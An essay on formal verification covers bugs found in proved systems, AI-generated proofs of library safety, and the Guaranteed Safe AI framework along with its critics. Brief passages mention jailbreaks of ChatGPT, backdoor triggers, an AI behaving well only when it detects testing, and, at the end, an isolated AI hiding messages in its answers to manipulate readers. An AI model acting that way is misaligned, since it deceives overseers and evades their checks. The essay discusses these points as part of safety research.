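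Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three of these programs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, looked for unstated assumptions, and ran the programs while a testing tool duplicated messages, reordered them and made disk operations fail. They found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the *shim layer*, the unproved code that connects the proved program to the network, the disk and the operating system.
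- Three were in the tools that carry out or manage the verification.
- Two were in specifications.

The researchers found no bugs in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers agree on the data, despite looking for more than eight months. Such protocols are notoriously hard to get right. In one year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs, they counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system.

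The shim-layer bugs were often simple. Verdi treated a single read from the network as a client's whole request, and crashed when the read returned only part of it. It also erased the old snapshot of its data before saving a new one, so a crash before the save finished lost both. Chapar used a network service that can deliver the same message twice, but its algorithm was designed for a reliable network, so a duplicated message could overwrite newer data with older data. Nine of the 11 bugs made a server crash or hang, a serious failing in programs meant mainly to keep a service running.

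One crash happened in code that a tool had generated from the proved program. If a computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others, a function on the leading computer ran out of memory while listing the missed requests. The function was correct in that it would have produced the right list with unlimited memory. Smith's phrase "relative consistency" describes this quite well.

The bug in IronFleet's specification resembles the one in Smith's factoring program, which was allowed to return 1 and 14. IronFleet's code carried out each request only once, even if the request arrived twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification had never required it. IronFleet's developers disagreed that this was a bug, saying that their definition of consistency did not include the protection and that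 they had known the specification lacked it. Somebody who built a banking program on top of IronFleet might have assumed that the protection was part of what had been verified.

The errors in the tools are more alarming. If the program that searched for proofs crashed, another tool misread the output and reported success, even when the code being checked asserted something false. IronFleet's distribution included incompatible files that caused such a crash. These faults were in the surrounding scripts and error handling, and the researchers found no critical error in the parts that do the logical reasoning.

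The study acknowledges that it covered only three systems, that all three were research prototypes, and that the number of bugs it missed is unknown. It also warns against comparing its total of 16 bugs with the 555 it counted in systems without proofs, since those systems are far larger, have many more users and do much more.

### Compilers, compression and a kernel

Fonseca and colleagues describe an earlier study that found much the same pattern in compilers. Researchers generated random programs and compared the results from 11 compilers. They found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. Every other compiler they tested had errors in its middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. They found no errors in CompCert's middle stages, which had proofs.

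CompCert's errors were in places that the proof did not cover. Several were in the front end, the part that first reads the program, which had no proof at the time. Others came from its description of the processor. The description omitted the 16-bit limit on numbers in one kind of instruction, so CompCert produced instructions with numbers that did not fit. This was a mismatch between model and world, but a mild one, because another program caught the faulty instructions before anyone could run them.

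The pattern continued when AI systems began to write both the program and the proof. In 2026, ten AI agents built a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct in the proof language Lean. One of the main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. A program that left all data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but the agents proved others too. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author removed the theorems, so that another AI agent would not know about the proof, and then had that agent attack the code.

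The agent ran about 106 million tests over a weekend and found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found two bugs outside that code. The part that reads archive files, which had no proof, accepted the size stated in a file without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes could crash the program. The other bug was in Lean's supporting software, which every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, it reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. When n was the largest number the machine could hold, 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the sum wrapped round to 23, and the program tried to read an enormous amount of data into 23 bytes.

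Some developers list what they have not proved. The best-known case is seL4, the small central part of an operating system, whose developers proved that its C code does what its specification says. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what remains:

- About 340 lines of handwritten assembly code are correct, in the version for ARM processors.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the system in the right initial state.
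- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Other devices with direct access to memory do not overwrite the kernel.
- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model includes every channel through which information could escape.

The developers acknowledge that the last assumption is false, because a program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes, and their model does not include timing. They conclude that the proof holds for the channels in the model.

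On their page, they make a fair case that a list like this is a strength, because it gives a reviewer a few specific things to check instead of many thousands of lines of code. They also accept Smith's main point, writing that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people have to validate those by other means. But these assumptions are much easier to check than those about Soviet decoys were, because an engineer can examine 340 lines of assembly code or test a memory chip.

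### From a few hundred lines to 123 libraries

In 1985, Smith put the limit of proof at several hundred lines of code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how far that limit has moved. Anthropic, an AI developer, worked with the verification company Theorem and used its own model, Claude, to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All of them are used so widely that Google already tests them continually with random inputs.

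Each of Google's tests is a small program that passes an input to a library and checks that nothing crashes, so Anthropic could turn "it did not crash on the inputs we tried" into "it does not crash on any input under 64 megabytes". Claude had to prove the stronger statement about the compiled program, and a separate program, Rocq, checked every step. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work covered 239 of these test programs and took a few weeks. Anthropic notes that formal verification had historically required years of expert effort.

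Claude's proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. It gives 600,000 lines as the typical size of a proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. If that ratio held for ten million instructions, the usual order-of-magnitude estimate for SDI, the proof would need about 330 million lines, less than twice what Claude had already written.

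The ratio probably would not hold for the missile defence, which would have run on hundreds of satellites at once, whereas Anthropic's programs each ran one step at a time on a single processor. That a program does not crash is also a much smaller claim than that it does its job. The 1985 and 2026 figures therefore do not measure quite the same thing. Even so, the objection that proofs could never cover programs of this size is now much weaker.

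Besides providing reassurance, the work uncovered errors. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds that years of random testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads structured text files. Smith had seen the same benefit in writing proofs.

Claude's proofs also cover one kind of hostile input completely, because the guarantee holds for every file under 64 megabytes that an attacker could choose. This is possible because a file is a string of bytes, and whether the program crashes depends only on the program, the bytes and the machine. A missile-defence program could have had a similar guarantee that the computer would keep running whatever numbers the sensors sent, which would have ruled out the overflowing track count. But whether the interceptor hits a warhead also depends on which objects in the sky are warheads, which no proof about the computer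 can determine.

Even the smaller guarantee depends on mathematical models of a RISC-V processor and of how Linux behaves. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that both models need checking by other means. He is optimistic about verification, but wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and name the property they have proved, partly because the social reasons for trusting the label have weakened. Readers used to trust it because few people attempted such difficult work, other researchers reviewed it closely, and a trivial specification would have damaged the author's reputation. AI has made proofs so easy to produce that nobody can review the specifications as fast as they appear.

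Tolmach and Klaus (2026) agree in *The proof is in the spec* that the hard part has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and models. Their employer sells this kind of expertise, so they have an interest in saying so, but the bugs in IronFleet's specification and in CompCert's description of the processor support their claim.

### Do failures really cluster at the edges?

Smith's argument suggests that failures in proved systems should come from mismatches between the program and its model or between the model and the world. The cases above seem to support this, but there are reasons to be cautious about that conclusion.

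Part of the pattern is true almost by definition. If a proof is valid, the proved code cannot violate its specification while the assumptions hold, so any failure must come from somewhere else. Ordinary software fails wherever there is a lot of difficult code. In the four systems without proofs, 390 of the 555 bugs were in data storage and management tools, which are large and complicated.

The count also depends on where people looked. Fonseca and colleagues focused on source code and specifications, and acknowledge that they may have undercounted bugs elsewhere, such as in the operating system. Their long search for protocol bugs is the best protection against this bias, because they looked for errors in the proved part and found none.

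Accidents are a more biased sample. Congress investigated Dhahran because 28 people died. A Patriot that missed a Scud over empty desert probably left no record, because the American batteries had no recorders running. A false alarm caused by the moon also makes a better story than one caused by electrical interference, and people have retold the first for decades. Nobody writes a report when an assumption turns out to be true, so a collection of failures cannot show how often models fail.

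Failures are also too easy to fit to the theory afterwards. One could blame Dhahran on a rounding error, which is a fault in the program, or on the assumption that crews would move every few hours, which is a fault in the model. One could also blame the officials who warned of "very long run times" without giving a number. All three descriptions are accurate, and a writer looking for faulty models will choose the second.

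The verified systems are better evidence because the boundary of each proof was fixed before anyone went looking for bugs. They support a limited version of Smith's claim, that capable people who prove their programs correct still make mistakes about what surrounds them. But these programs were surrounded mostly by other software. Engineers know that networks duplicate messages and that disks fail halfway through a write, and they can reproduce these failures whenever they like. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of automatic tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found. SDI's engineers could not have built such tests for Soviet decoys in 1985, because only the Soviets knew what the decoys would look like.

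## What does guaranteed-safe AI ask of a world model?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed proofs about what an AI system does to the world around it. This is more ambitious than the proofs of compilers and compression libraries, which concern what happens inside a computer. The paper's seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prominent AI researchers who have warned that advanced AI could threaten human survival. The paper argues that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that their developers should meet standards at least as strict.

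### Three parts around an AI system

The proposal adds three parts to the AI system. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification as long as the world behaves as the model describes. Outputs take effect only after the verifier approves them, so the AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands.

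Without a world model, a specification can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs, as McCarthy's rule for clearing planes to land does. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about outcomes, which also require a description of the system's surroundings.

Their definition sets three conditions:

- The specification expresses how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
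- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model.
- The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, if feasible, over-approximates them conservatively.

The condition on the world model is the hardest to meet. The model must include every *relevant* effect, though it needn't be a complete model of the world, and "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" allows the right level of detail to depend on the specification and the setting. Somebody still has to decide which effects are relevant before the system goes into use, as the Air Force did in 1957 when it considered meteors but left out the moon.

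Over-approximation makes this easier, because a model that allows more than can really happen doesn't have to be accurate. If the model includes everything the real surroundings can do, and a system is safe under every behaviour in the model, the system is safe in reality. But the qualifier "if feasible" weakens the guarantee considerably, because a model that is not an over-approximation may leave out a behaviour that causes an accident.

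### The guarantee as a formula

One way to write the guarantee is

for every m in M: P<sub>m</sub>(π violates φ) ≤ ε

- π (pi) is the AI system, treated as a rule for choosing the next action from everything it has observed and done so far. The rule may involve chance.
- m is one world model. Given the current state of the world and an action, it supplies the probabilities of what happens next and of what the system will observe.
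- M is the stated set of models that the guarantee covers.
- φ (phi) is the safety specification.
- P<sub>m</sub> is a probability calculated on the assumption that m is true.
- ε (epsilon) is the highest probability of a violation that people are willing to accept. If it is 0, the system never violates the specification in any of the models.

Every probability in the formula is defined within a model, so the bound applies to the real world only if M includes a model that correctly describes or over-approximates the relevant part of the world.

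### A car and a pedestrian

The paper sketches eight applications, including a self-driving car. The car's world model is a set of driving scenarios. Each describes the car's other components, the people and objects nearby and how they might behave, the road layout, the time of day and the weather. Experts would write some of this, and computers would learn the rest from data. The specification is a "rulebook" that ranks some rules above others, so avoiding a collision can take priority over staying in lane.

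Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres a second, towards a pedestrian standing at the kerb. It covers 7 metres in the half second it takes to react and another 14 metres braking at 7 metres per second squared, so it needs 21 metres to stop.

Nobody can predict exactly what the pedestrian will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people with *nondeterminism*, which means the model lists the possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to check them all. In the simplest such model, the pedestrian can step out at any moment. The verifier rejects any plan to keep driving at 50 km/h, because the pedestrian might step out when the car is 10 metres away and too close to stop. To be accepted, a plan would have to slow the car to about 32 km/h at 10 metres, 20 km/h at 5 metres and walking pace over the last metre.

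This car would be very safe but would drive very slowly past every bus stop. The engineers could let it go faster by narrowing the model, for instance by assuming that pedestrians behind a railing stay there, but the guarantee would no longer cover a child who climbs over. They also have to describe the road surface, because the car would need 105 metres to stop on ice that limited braking to 1 metre per second squared. For conditions outside its scenarios, the car would have a backup system with a smaller specification and weaker assumptions.

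So far the car always sees the pedestrian. Suppose instead that its camera and its laser scanner each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If they fail independently, they miss the same pedestrian 1 time in a million. If fog causes all the failures and blinds both at once, they miss the same pedestrian 1 time in 1,000. An engineer who doesn't know which is true can put both models in M. The formula requires the bound to hold for every model in M, so ε can be no lower than 1 in 1,000.

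The framework also allows a *distribution* over models, which gives each one a probability. An engineer who is 99 percent sure that the failures are independent would get an average of about 1 in 91,000. This figure is much better, but it depends on the 99 percent being justified. A set is better when nobody has good grounds for choosing that probability.

The acceptable value of ε depends on how often the situation arises. A fleet of cars that passed a billion pedestrians a year would fail to see 1,000 of them at an ε of 1 in a million, and a million of them at 1 in 1,000. The authors therefore want society to limit how many accidents of each size may happen in a year, and to derive the specification from those limits.

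### What counts as harm?

The car's specification is fairly easy to write because a collision is a physical event. A rule against harmful advice from a chatbot is much harder to write, because almost anything in the user's life can affect whether the advice does harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a causal definition of harm, in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Under this definition, a drug that leaves a patient half cured when a better drug was available causes no harm if the default is no treatment, but does cause harm if the default is the best available treatment. Whoever writes the model has to choose the default. They call the definition a starting point and admit that using it in a complex world model would be challenging.

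"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications on a scale from 0, meaning no specification, to 7, meaning one that covers everything people might want in every situation. The paper describes narrow tasks as more promising in the near term, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. Even the synthesiser needs a list of pathogens, and to reject dangerous sequences that nobody has listed, it also needs a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

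### From a test result to a proved bound

The authors rank verifiers on a separate scale, which begins with ordinary testing.

| Level | What the verifier does | What people get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Produces nothing quantitative | No guarantee |
| 1–3 | Runs tests, from improvised ones to standard sets and randomly varied templates | A record of passes and failures |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for inputs that break the system, at level 5 by looking at its internal states as well | A record of a harder search |
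| 6–7 | Uses a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A guarantee only in the limit |
| 8 | Adds a formula for how much the search has left uncovered | A guarantee after a finite time |
| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure | A bound that holds within the world model |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read | A bound that people can check themselves |

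According to the paper, only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. It rates level 9 as sufficient for a formal proof, because a checking program of a few hundred lines can confirm a proof that no person could read. When Anthropic replaced Google's random tests of software libraries with machine-checked proofs, it moved from about level 4 or 5 to level 9.

Even a level 10 proof would not cover driving on ice if the world model left ice out.

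### Why the authors want more than tests

The paper gives several reasons, of varying strength, for not relying on tests alone. One is that testers miss things. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Another is that a developer could plant a trigger in a model and make it cryptographically hard for anyone else to detect. As with Garwin's decoys, the danger comes from people trying to make the system fail.

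The paper also objects that conditions can change after testing. Its example is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver having to intervene. One might conclude that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles. Even on the road where it was tested, the clean run is only modest evidence for this, because a car that failed exactly once per million miles on average would still have a 37 percent chance of one. And once other drivers are used to such cars, they may start to drive more aggressively around them, so the test record would no longer describe real traffic. Powerful AI systems could change their own surroundings in the same way, and the paper argues that developers should assume they will.

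The most distinctive worry behind guaranteed-safe AI is that an advanced system might detect that it is being tested and behave well only for that reason. More tests of the same kind would not reveal this, but a proof covering all inputs would, because those inputs include the ones the system takes for real use.

The argument from the history of engineering is less convincing. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4 percent per decade after engineers had developed a deeper theory. But engineers also learned from the many bridges that had fallen, so the improvement came partly from experience with bridges in use.

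Parnas used similar premises to argue that nobody should trust the missile defence. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude instead that developers should write down a model and prove things about it. They still recommend testing as one of several layers of protection, and say that a guarantee can rest partly on empirical evidence. They therefore disagree with Parnas about whether anyone can write a good enough model without first seeing the system in real use.

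### Who writes the model?

Dalrymple and colleagues give world models a scale of their own:

- **Level 0:** There is no model, and the assumptions are hidden in the training data and the design of the AI system.
- **Level 1:** A trained simulator predicts what will happen, but nobody can see how.
- **Level 2:** Machine learning produces many possible causal models, and people check that it gives enough weight to the ones scientists already use.
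- **Level 3:** Human experts have fully audited the causal models, which a machine may have helped to write.
- **Level 4:** Somebody has proved that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.
- **Level 5:** There is no model because the specification holds in every possible world.

Level 5 suits mathematical tasks, such as finding a greatest common divisor. Level 4 would require an enormous amount of computation for anything complicated. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that hand-built models, such as those engineers use for aircraft controllers, would reach level 4 or 5. This seems generous, since an engineer can write a very good model of an aircraft without proving that it follows from physics.

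They doubt that anyone could write an accurate enough model of people, economies or ecosystems by hand. One of their suggestions is to have language models write the world model as a *probabilistic program*, which is ordinary code with explicit probabilities in it, so that people could read it and question particular lines. Another is to learn a distribution over theories from data, because many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations, while a system that considers several theories can detect when their predictions differ. Calculating that distribution exactly is usually intractable, so the system would have to approximate it.

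Most of what AI companies call world models would be at level 1. These are neural networks that learn from video or experience to predict what happens next, so that a robot or a software agent can use the predictions to plan or practise. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), for example, learned mainly from video and helps robot arms plan how to move objects. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) turns a written description into a scene that a person or an AI agent can explore. A developer can judge a model like V-JEPA 2 by whether a robot using it picks up a cup. But an auditor cannot read the model's assumptions about cups, because they are spread across the network's weights, and the model may leave out rare events without anyone noticing.

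Some researchers want to combine the two kinds. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model from experience and build a simpler, symbolic version alongside it that a verifier can use. As evidence that this is feasible, it cites research in which agents learned simplified models with a measurable error. This would be an advance on a simulator that comes with no estimate of its accuracy. But it is still mainly a research vision, and an agent that learns only from experience has no data about situations it has never met.

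### An explicit model in Smith's diagram

The 2024 paper cites neither Smith nor Parnas, but its parts fit easily into Smith's diagram of computer, model and world. The AI system takes the place of the program, and the world model is in the middle. The verifier checks only the relation between the system and the model, so the proof doesn't cover the relation between the model and the world. The paper acknowledges that people must have other reasons to trust the model.

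Guaranteed-safe AI, unlike the earlier warning system at Thule, makes the world model a separate object that people can inspect. At Thule, the assumption about where echoes came from was buried in the equipment and the software. If the designers had written it down, an astronomer might have read it and pointed out that the moon also reflects radar. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" expresses the hope that regulators and the public will challenge a world model's assumptions in the same way. False statements in the model are easier to challenge than important omissions.

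The model can also represent its own uncertainty, as a set of possibilities or a probability distribution. A warning system that always reserved a probability of 1 percent for unknown sources of echoes could not have reported an attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Somebody would still have had to choose the 1 percent, and critics dispute whether such allowances can account for a serious mistake in the model.

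### ARIA changes course

Dalrymple went on to lead Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Work began in mid-2024. In a funding call, ARIA described the original aim as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to identify and reduce the risks of other AI agents. One group of teams would develop the mathematical languages and tools, another would train AI to use them, and a third would apply them to real problems. By April 2025, nine teams had funding for applying the tools to real problems, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

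ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that one team, which chose pharmaceutical supply chains as its domain, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models of how supply chains work. So many interviews for a single domain suggest that much of the effort goes into finding out what to model.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the plan to train its own AI. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon have many of the abilities the programme needed anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from this work to the tools.

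ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications in the physical world and turned to cybersecurity. The original applications were meant to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper, with much less risk than a general-purpose chatbot. According to ARIA, this plan had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which proved wrong. Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, took over as director. In her revised thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

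Eight cybersecurity projects now share £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is still pursuing the wider goal. Its *Funded projects* lists teams doing theoretical work meant to help people model and over-approximate many kinds of system, and Ammann still hopes to extend the work to power grids, transport and medical devices. For subjects such as climate and epidemics, she suggests that the aim of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency", which is close to the change of vocabulary that Smith wanted.

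The largest environment in which an AI system has such a guarantee has not been established, and neither the 2024 paper nor the 2026 thesis reports a guarantee for an open environment. The paper's examples of hand-built world models come from settings that engineers know well or can control, and include a 2020 case study of a racing car steered by a neural network. Ammann's main example of verified software in use is the seL4 kernel, which withstood sustained attacks by testers aboard a manned helicopter. That proof covered the kernel but not the helicopter's physical surroundings. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also states that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems will behave.

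ARIA said it chose cybersecurity because it was urgent, but the choice also makes the world model much easier to write. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a verified firewall, a program that decides which messages may pass between two networks. As with Claude's proofs about files, the world model can allow every possible sequence of bytes, and the firewall can still work correctly. If a world model for a power grid allowed every physically possible combination of storms, breakdowns and human mistakes, no controller could prevent blackouts in all of them.

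## Can a guarantee survive an error in the world model?

A verifier checks an AI system against a world model, so its guarantee is only as reliable as that model. Critics raised this problem within months of the 2024 paper. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argued that people would at best get guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour in the physical world, over short periods. He does not cite Smith, but he shares the concern about the gap between the model and the world.

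### The lander and the landing

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which NASA landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that the lander's software would not fail because of bugs in its own code. This did not guarantee a successful landing, or even that the computer would not fail from a short circuit or a defective transistor. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from 50 percent to about 40.

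Similarly, no manufacturer sells a self-driving car with a proof that it will not crash, even though lives depend on these cars and companies have invested heavily in them. Dickson thinks that if such valuable proofs were practical, several examples would come to mind. The lack of examples is fair evidence that the proofs were impractical with the tools of 2024, but weaker evidence about later tools, since AI has made proofs much easier to produce. But he expected AI to help with proofs, and doubted that it would help nearly as much with models and specifications.

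He also pointed out that a model needs *initial conditions*, meaning data about the state of the world at the start. Even a perfect theory of the brain could not predict what a particular brain will do without a detailed description of that brain. Google scientists had recently mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Simulations of living things are similarly limited. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which has two billion atoms. A human body has some 36 trillion cells.

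Dickson cited these numbers because he thought nobody could prove a DNA sequence harmless without simulating a whole human body for years. A commenter on his post objected that the framework's creators had proposed narrower checks, such as ensuring that a DNA synthesiser cannot produce certain pathogens. Dickson also thought advocates were promising a failure rate of zero, but the 2024 paper accepts any proved upper limit on the probability of failure. Both corrections are fair, but they don't answer his main point, because a proved limit of 1 percent is as much a claim about the model as a proved limit of zero.

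Defenders of the approach accept this. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an essay in its favour, explains that engineers would verify that the car will not crash in some situation if Newtonian physics is correct, but would not verify the physics itself.

### Are the laws of physics enough?

Steve Omohundro, one of the 2024 paper's authors, replied to Dickson that physicists already have a complete set of laws for everyday matter. Later that month, he wrote in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (Omohundro, 2024) that he had seen a lot of misunderstanding about the state of physics and how engineers build on it.

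He relied on the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that modern physical theories specify the energies at which they apply. Once experiments have confirmed a theory in that range, physicists can be confident that it will stay accurate there. The theory that covers everyday life combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity. Carroll claims only that physicists understand this level of description, not the higher levels used to describe cells, traffic or governments.

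Knowing the laws of physics does not guarantee a usable model. *The Theory of Everything* (Laughlin and Pines, 2000) presents the equation that governs air, water, rocks and people, then explains why it reveals little about many of them. If a computer needs N numbers to describe the quantum state of one particle, it needs N<sup>k</sup> numbers for k particles. If N is 1,000, describing ten particles, which is roughly the limit for accurate solutions, takes 10<sup>30</sup> numbers.

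*From digital hype to analogue reality*, an article on simulation, quotes Paul Dirac's remark, from around 1929, that physicists knew the laws behind all of chemistry but that the equations were "much too complicated to be soluble." Physicists get further with approximations, but they choose these partly by checking them against experiments. Laughlin and Pines warned that the approximations therefore tend to be least reliable when there is little experimental data and the behaviour has no precedent. A safety proof for a new kind of AI system would often face those conditions.

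In Omohundro's favour, we can often use physics to prove that something is impossible even when we cannot predict what will happen. For example, conservation of energy limits how high a pendulum can swing, and we can know that limit without calculating the pendulum's path.

A designer can't determine from the laws of physics which objects to include in a world model. Engineers in 1960 knew how the moon moves and how radio waves bounce off it, so better physics would not have prevented the false alarm at Thule.

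### Accurate without being exact

The best reply to Dickson came from Nora Ammann, who later became director of ARIA's programme. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Ammann agreed that a model is never a perfect copy of the world but argued that it does not have to be. For example, a model might put a machine's temperature below 50 degrees and leave open whether it is 20 or 43. If the real temperature always stays below 50, the model is accurate, and engineers can prove that a part that melts at 60 degrees will not melt.

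This is over-approximation, and a short proof shows why it works. Let R be the set of everything that could really happen while the AI system is running. Let d(r) be the description of a real course of events r in the model's terms. For a car, this might be the positions and speeds of everything nearby. Let B be the set of behaviours that the model allows, and U the set of behaviours that the specification counts as unsafe. The argument has three premises:

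- *Coverage:* for every r in R, d(r) is in B.
- *Verification:* nothing in B is in U.
- *Recognition:* if r is harmful, d(r) is in U.

Coverage implies that the description of any real course of events r is in B. Verification implies that this description is not in U, and recognition then implies that r is not harmful. This holds for every r, so the system never causes the harm.

The proof shows that a simplified model can support a conclusion about the world. The car in the earlier example used a very crude model, in which a pedestrian could step into the road at any moment. No real pedestrian is that unpredictable, but everything a real pedestrian at the kerb might do is in B, so the car is safe around real pedestrians too.

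Allowing a range of values also deals with much of the problem of initial conditions. Engineers don't need to know exactly where a pedestrian is standing if they let the model start from every position within half a metre of the measured one. Ammann made the general point that exact starting data matter for exact predictions, but often people only need to know that some quantity will stay below a limit.

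Allowing a range of starting points works less well when small differences grow quickly. If they double every second, an uncertainty of 1 centimetre becomes about 10 metres after 10 seconds and about 10 kilometres after 20. The model would still be sound, meaning it covers everything that can happen, but it would soon allow almost anything. Ammann therefore recommends the approach for subjects that scientists understand well and that chaotic behaviour does not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots.

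The verifier can establish only the verification premise. Coverage is a claim about how the model relates to the world, so over-approximation has not removed Smith's problem. Dalrymple and colleagues define a "sound abstraction" mathematically, but their definition compares one model with a more detailed one, and someone still has to check the detailed model against the world.

People also have to check whether the proof describes the machine they are using. Dickson noted that a buyer cannot easily check that the circuits match the design and contain no defects or hidden back doors. Ammann suggested cryptographic methods for tying a proof to a particular system, but acknowledged that these depend on nobody having tampered with the hardware.

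Over-approximation does weaken the premise, which makes it more likely to be true. For example, "the temperature is below 50" is more likely to be true than "the temperature is 43.2". The question is how weak the premise can become before the guarantee is useless.

### A radar that allows for anything

The radar at Thule is a good test case, although the participants in this dispute did not discuss it. Suppose its designers had wanted to prove that their software never raises the alarm unless missiles are coming.

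The radar's designers could have used a model that lists the known sources of echoes, such as missiles, meteors and disturbances in the atmosphere. If each source has its own pattern, they could write a program that responds only to the missile pattern and prove it correct under that model. But the proof does not apply to the night of 5 October 1960, because the echoes came from the moon, which is not on the list.

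At the other extreme, they could have used a model in which anything can cause any pattern of echoes. This model is sound, because it includes whatever the moon does. But it also allows a harmless object to produce any pattern that might set off the alarm, so only a program that never raises the alarm can pass. If the specification also requires an alarm whenever there is a real attack, no program can pass, because an attack and a harmless object may produce the same echoes.

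Better equipment can make the choice less stark. Suppose the radar had put a different code on every pulse, so that the computer could tell which pulse an echo came from. It could then have measured each object's true distance and ignored everything beyond 3,000 miles. The model could have allowed any object beyond that distance, and the designers would have needed to assume only that the equipment worked and that radio waves travel at the speed of light. The moon would not have caused a false alarm, even if the designers had never thought of it. The satellites that set off false alarms in 1961 would still have done so, because they flew within range.

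The argument about DNA involves the same trade-off. Dickson's simulation of a whole body would permit every harmless sequence, but nobody can build it. Ammann proposed checking only whether a virus can get into a human cell. A computer would model how each protein the virus makes interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, in a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, it cannot infect anyone. She acknowledged that this test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, which have to get into cells to work.

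In a comment on her post, Omohundro described a much cruder filter. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the synthesiser would make only those. The machine would then need no model of biology, though the board still would. However, researchers often want the machine to make new sequences, and they could not do so until the board had approved each one.

Ammann's test is the most interesting of the three because it might be both sound and useful, but biologists would have to be sure they had listed every way in, and her critics doubt they could be. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proofs of this kind would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He noted that scientists had only recently discovered RNA in the human gut that folds into rectangles, and knew little about what it did.

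Hatfield-Dodds had attended the workshop where the framework paper took shape and had been offered a place on the paper. Replying to Ammann, he called it "risible" to claim that over-approximations could be both sound and informative, and asked for a demonstration. The firewall example shows that his objection is too strong in general, but his request is reasonable for open physical environments. Another commenter replied that the paper was less than a year old and that several funded projects were under way, which was also reasonable in early 2025. Ammann's 2026 thesis still did not include such a demonstration.

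### Harms the model has no words for

Over-approximation can make a world model cover every possible value of the quantities it contains, but it doesn't help developers recognize a quantity they have left out, which may be the one that causes the failure.

Ammann's DNA test has this limitation because it checks only whether a virus can infect a person. A sequence could also kill people without infecting them, by making a bacterium produce a poison or by encoding a virus that destroys crops. The verifier would approve both sequences even if the model were perfectly accurate about cell membranes. Somebody could add poisons and crops to the model, but only after thinking of them.

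In a more subtle example, Ammann considered a dangerous AI system that people keep isolated and use only to answer questions. Such a system might hide messages in its answers, for instance to manipulate its readers. Her solution is to require a proof that the answer is correct and that it is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so it can convey at most one *bit*, the amount of information in a single yes or no.

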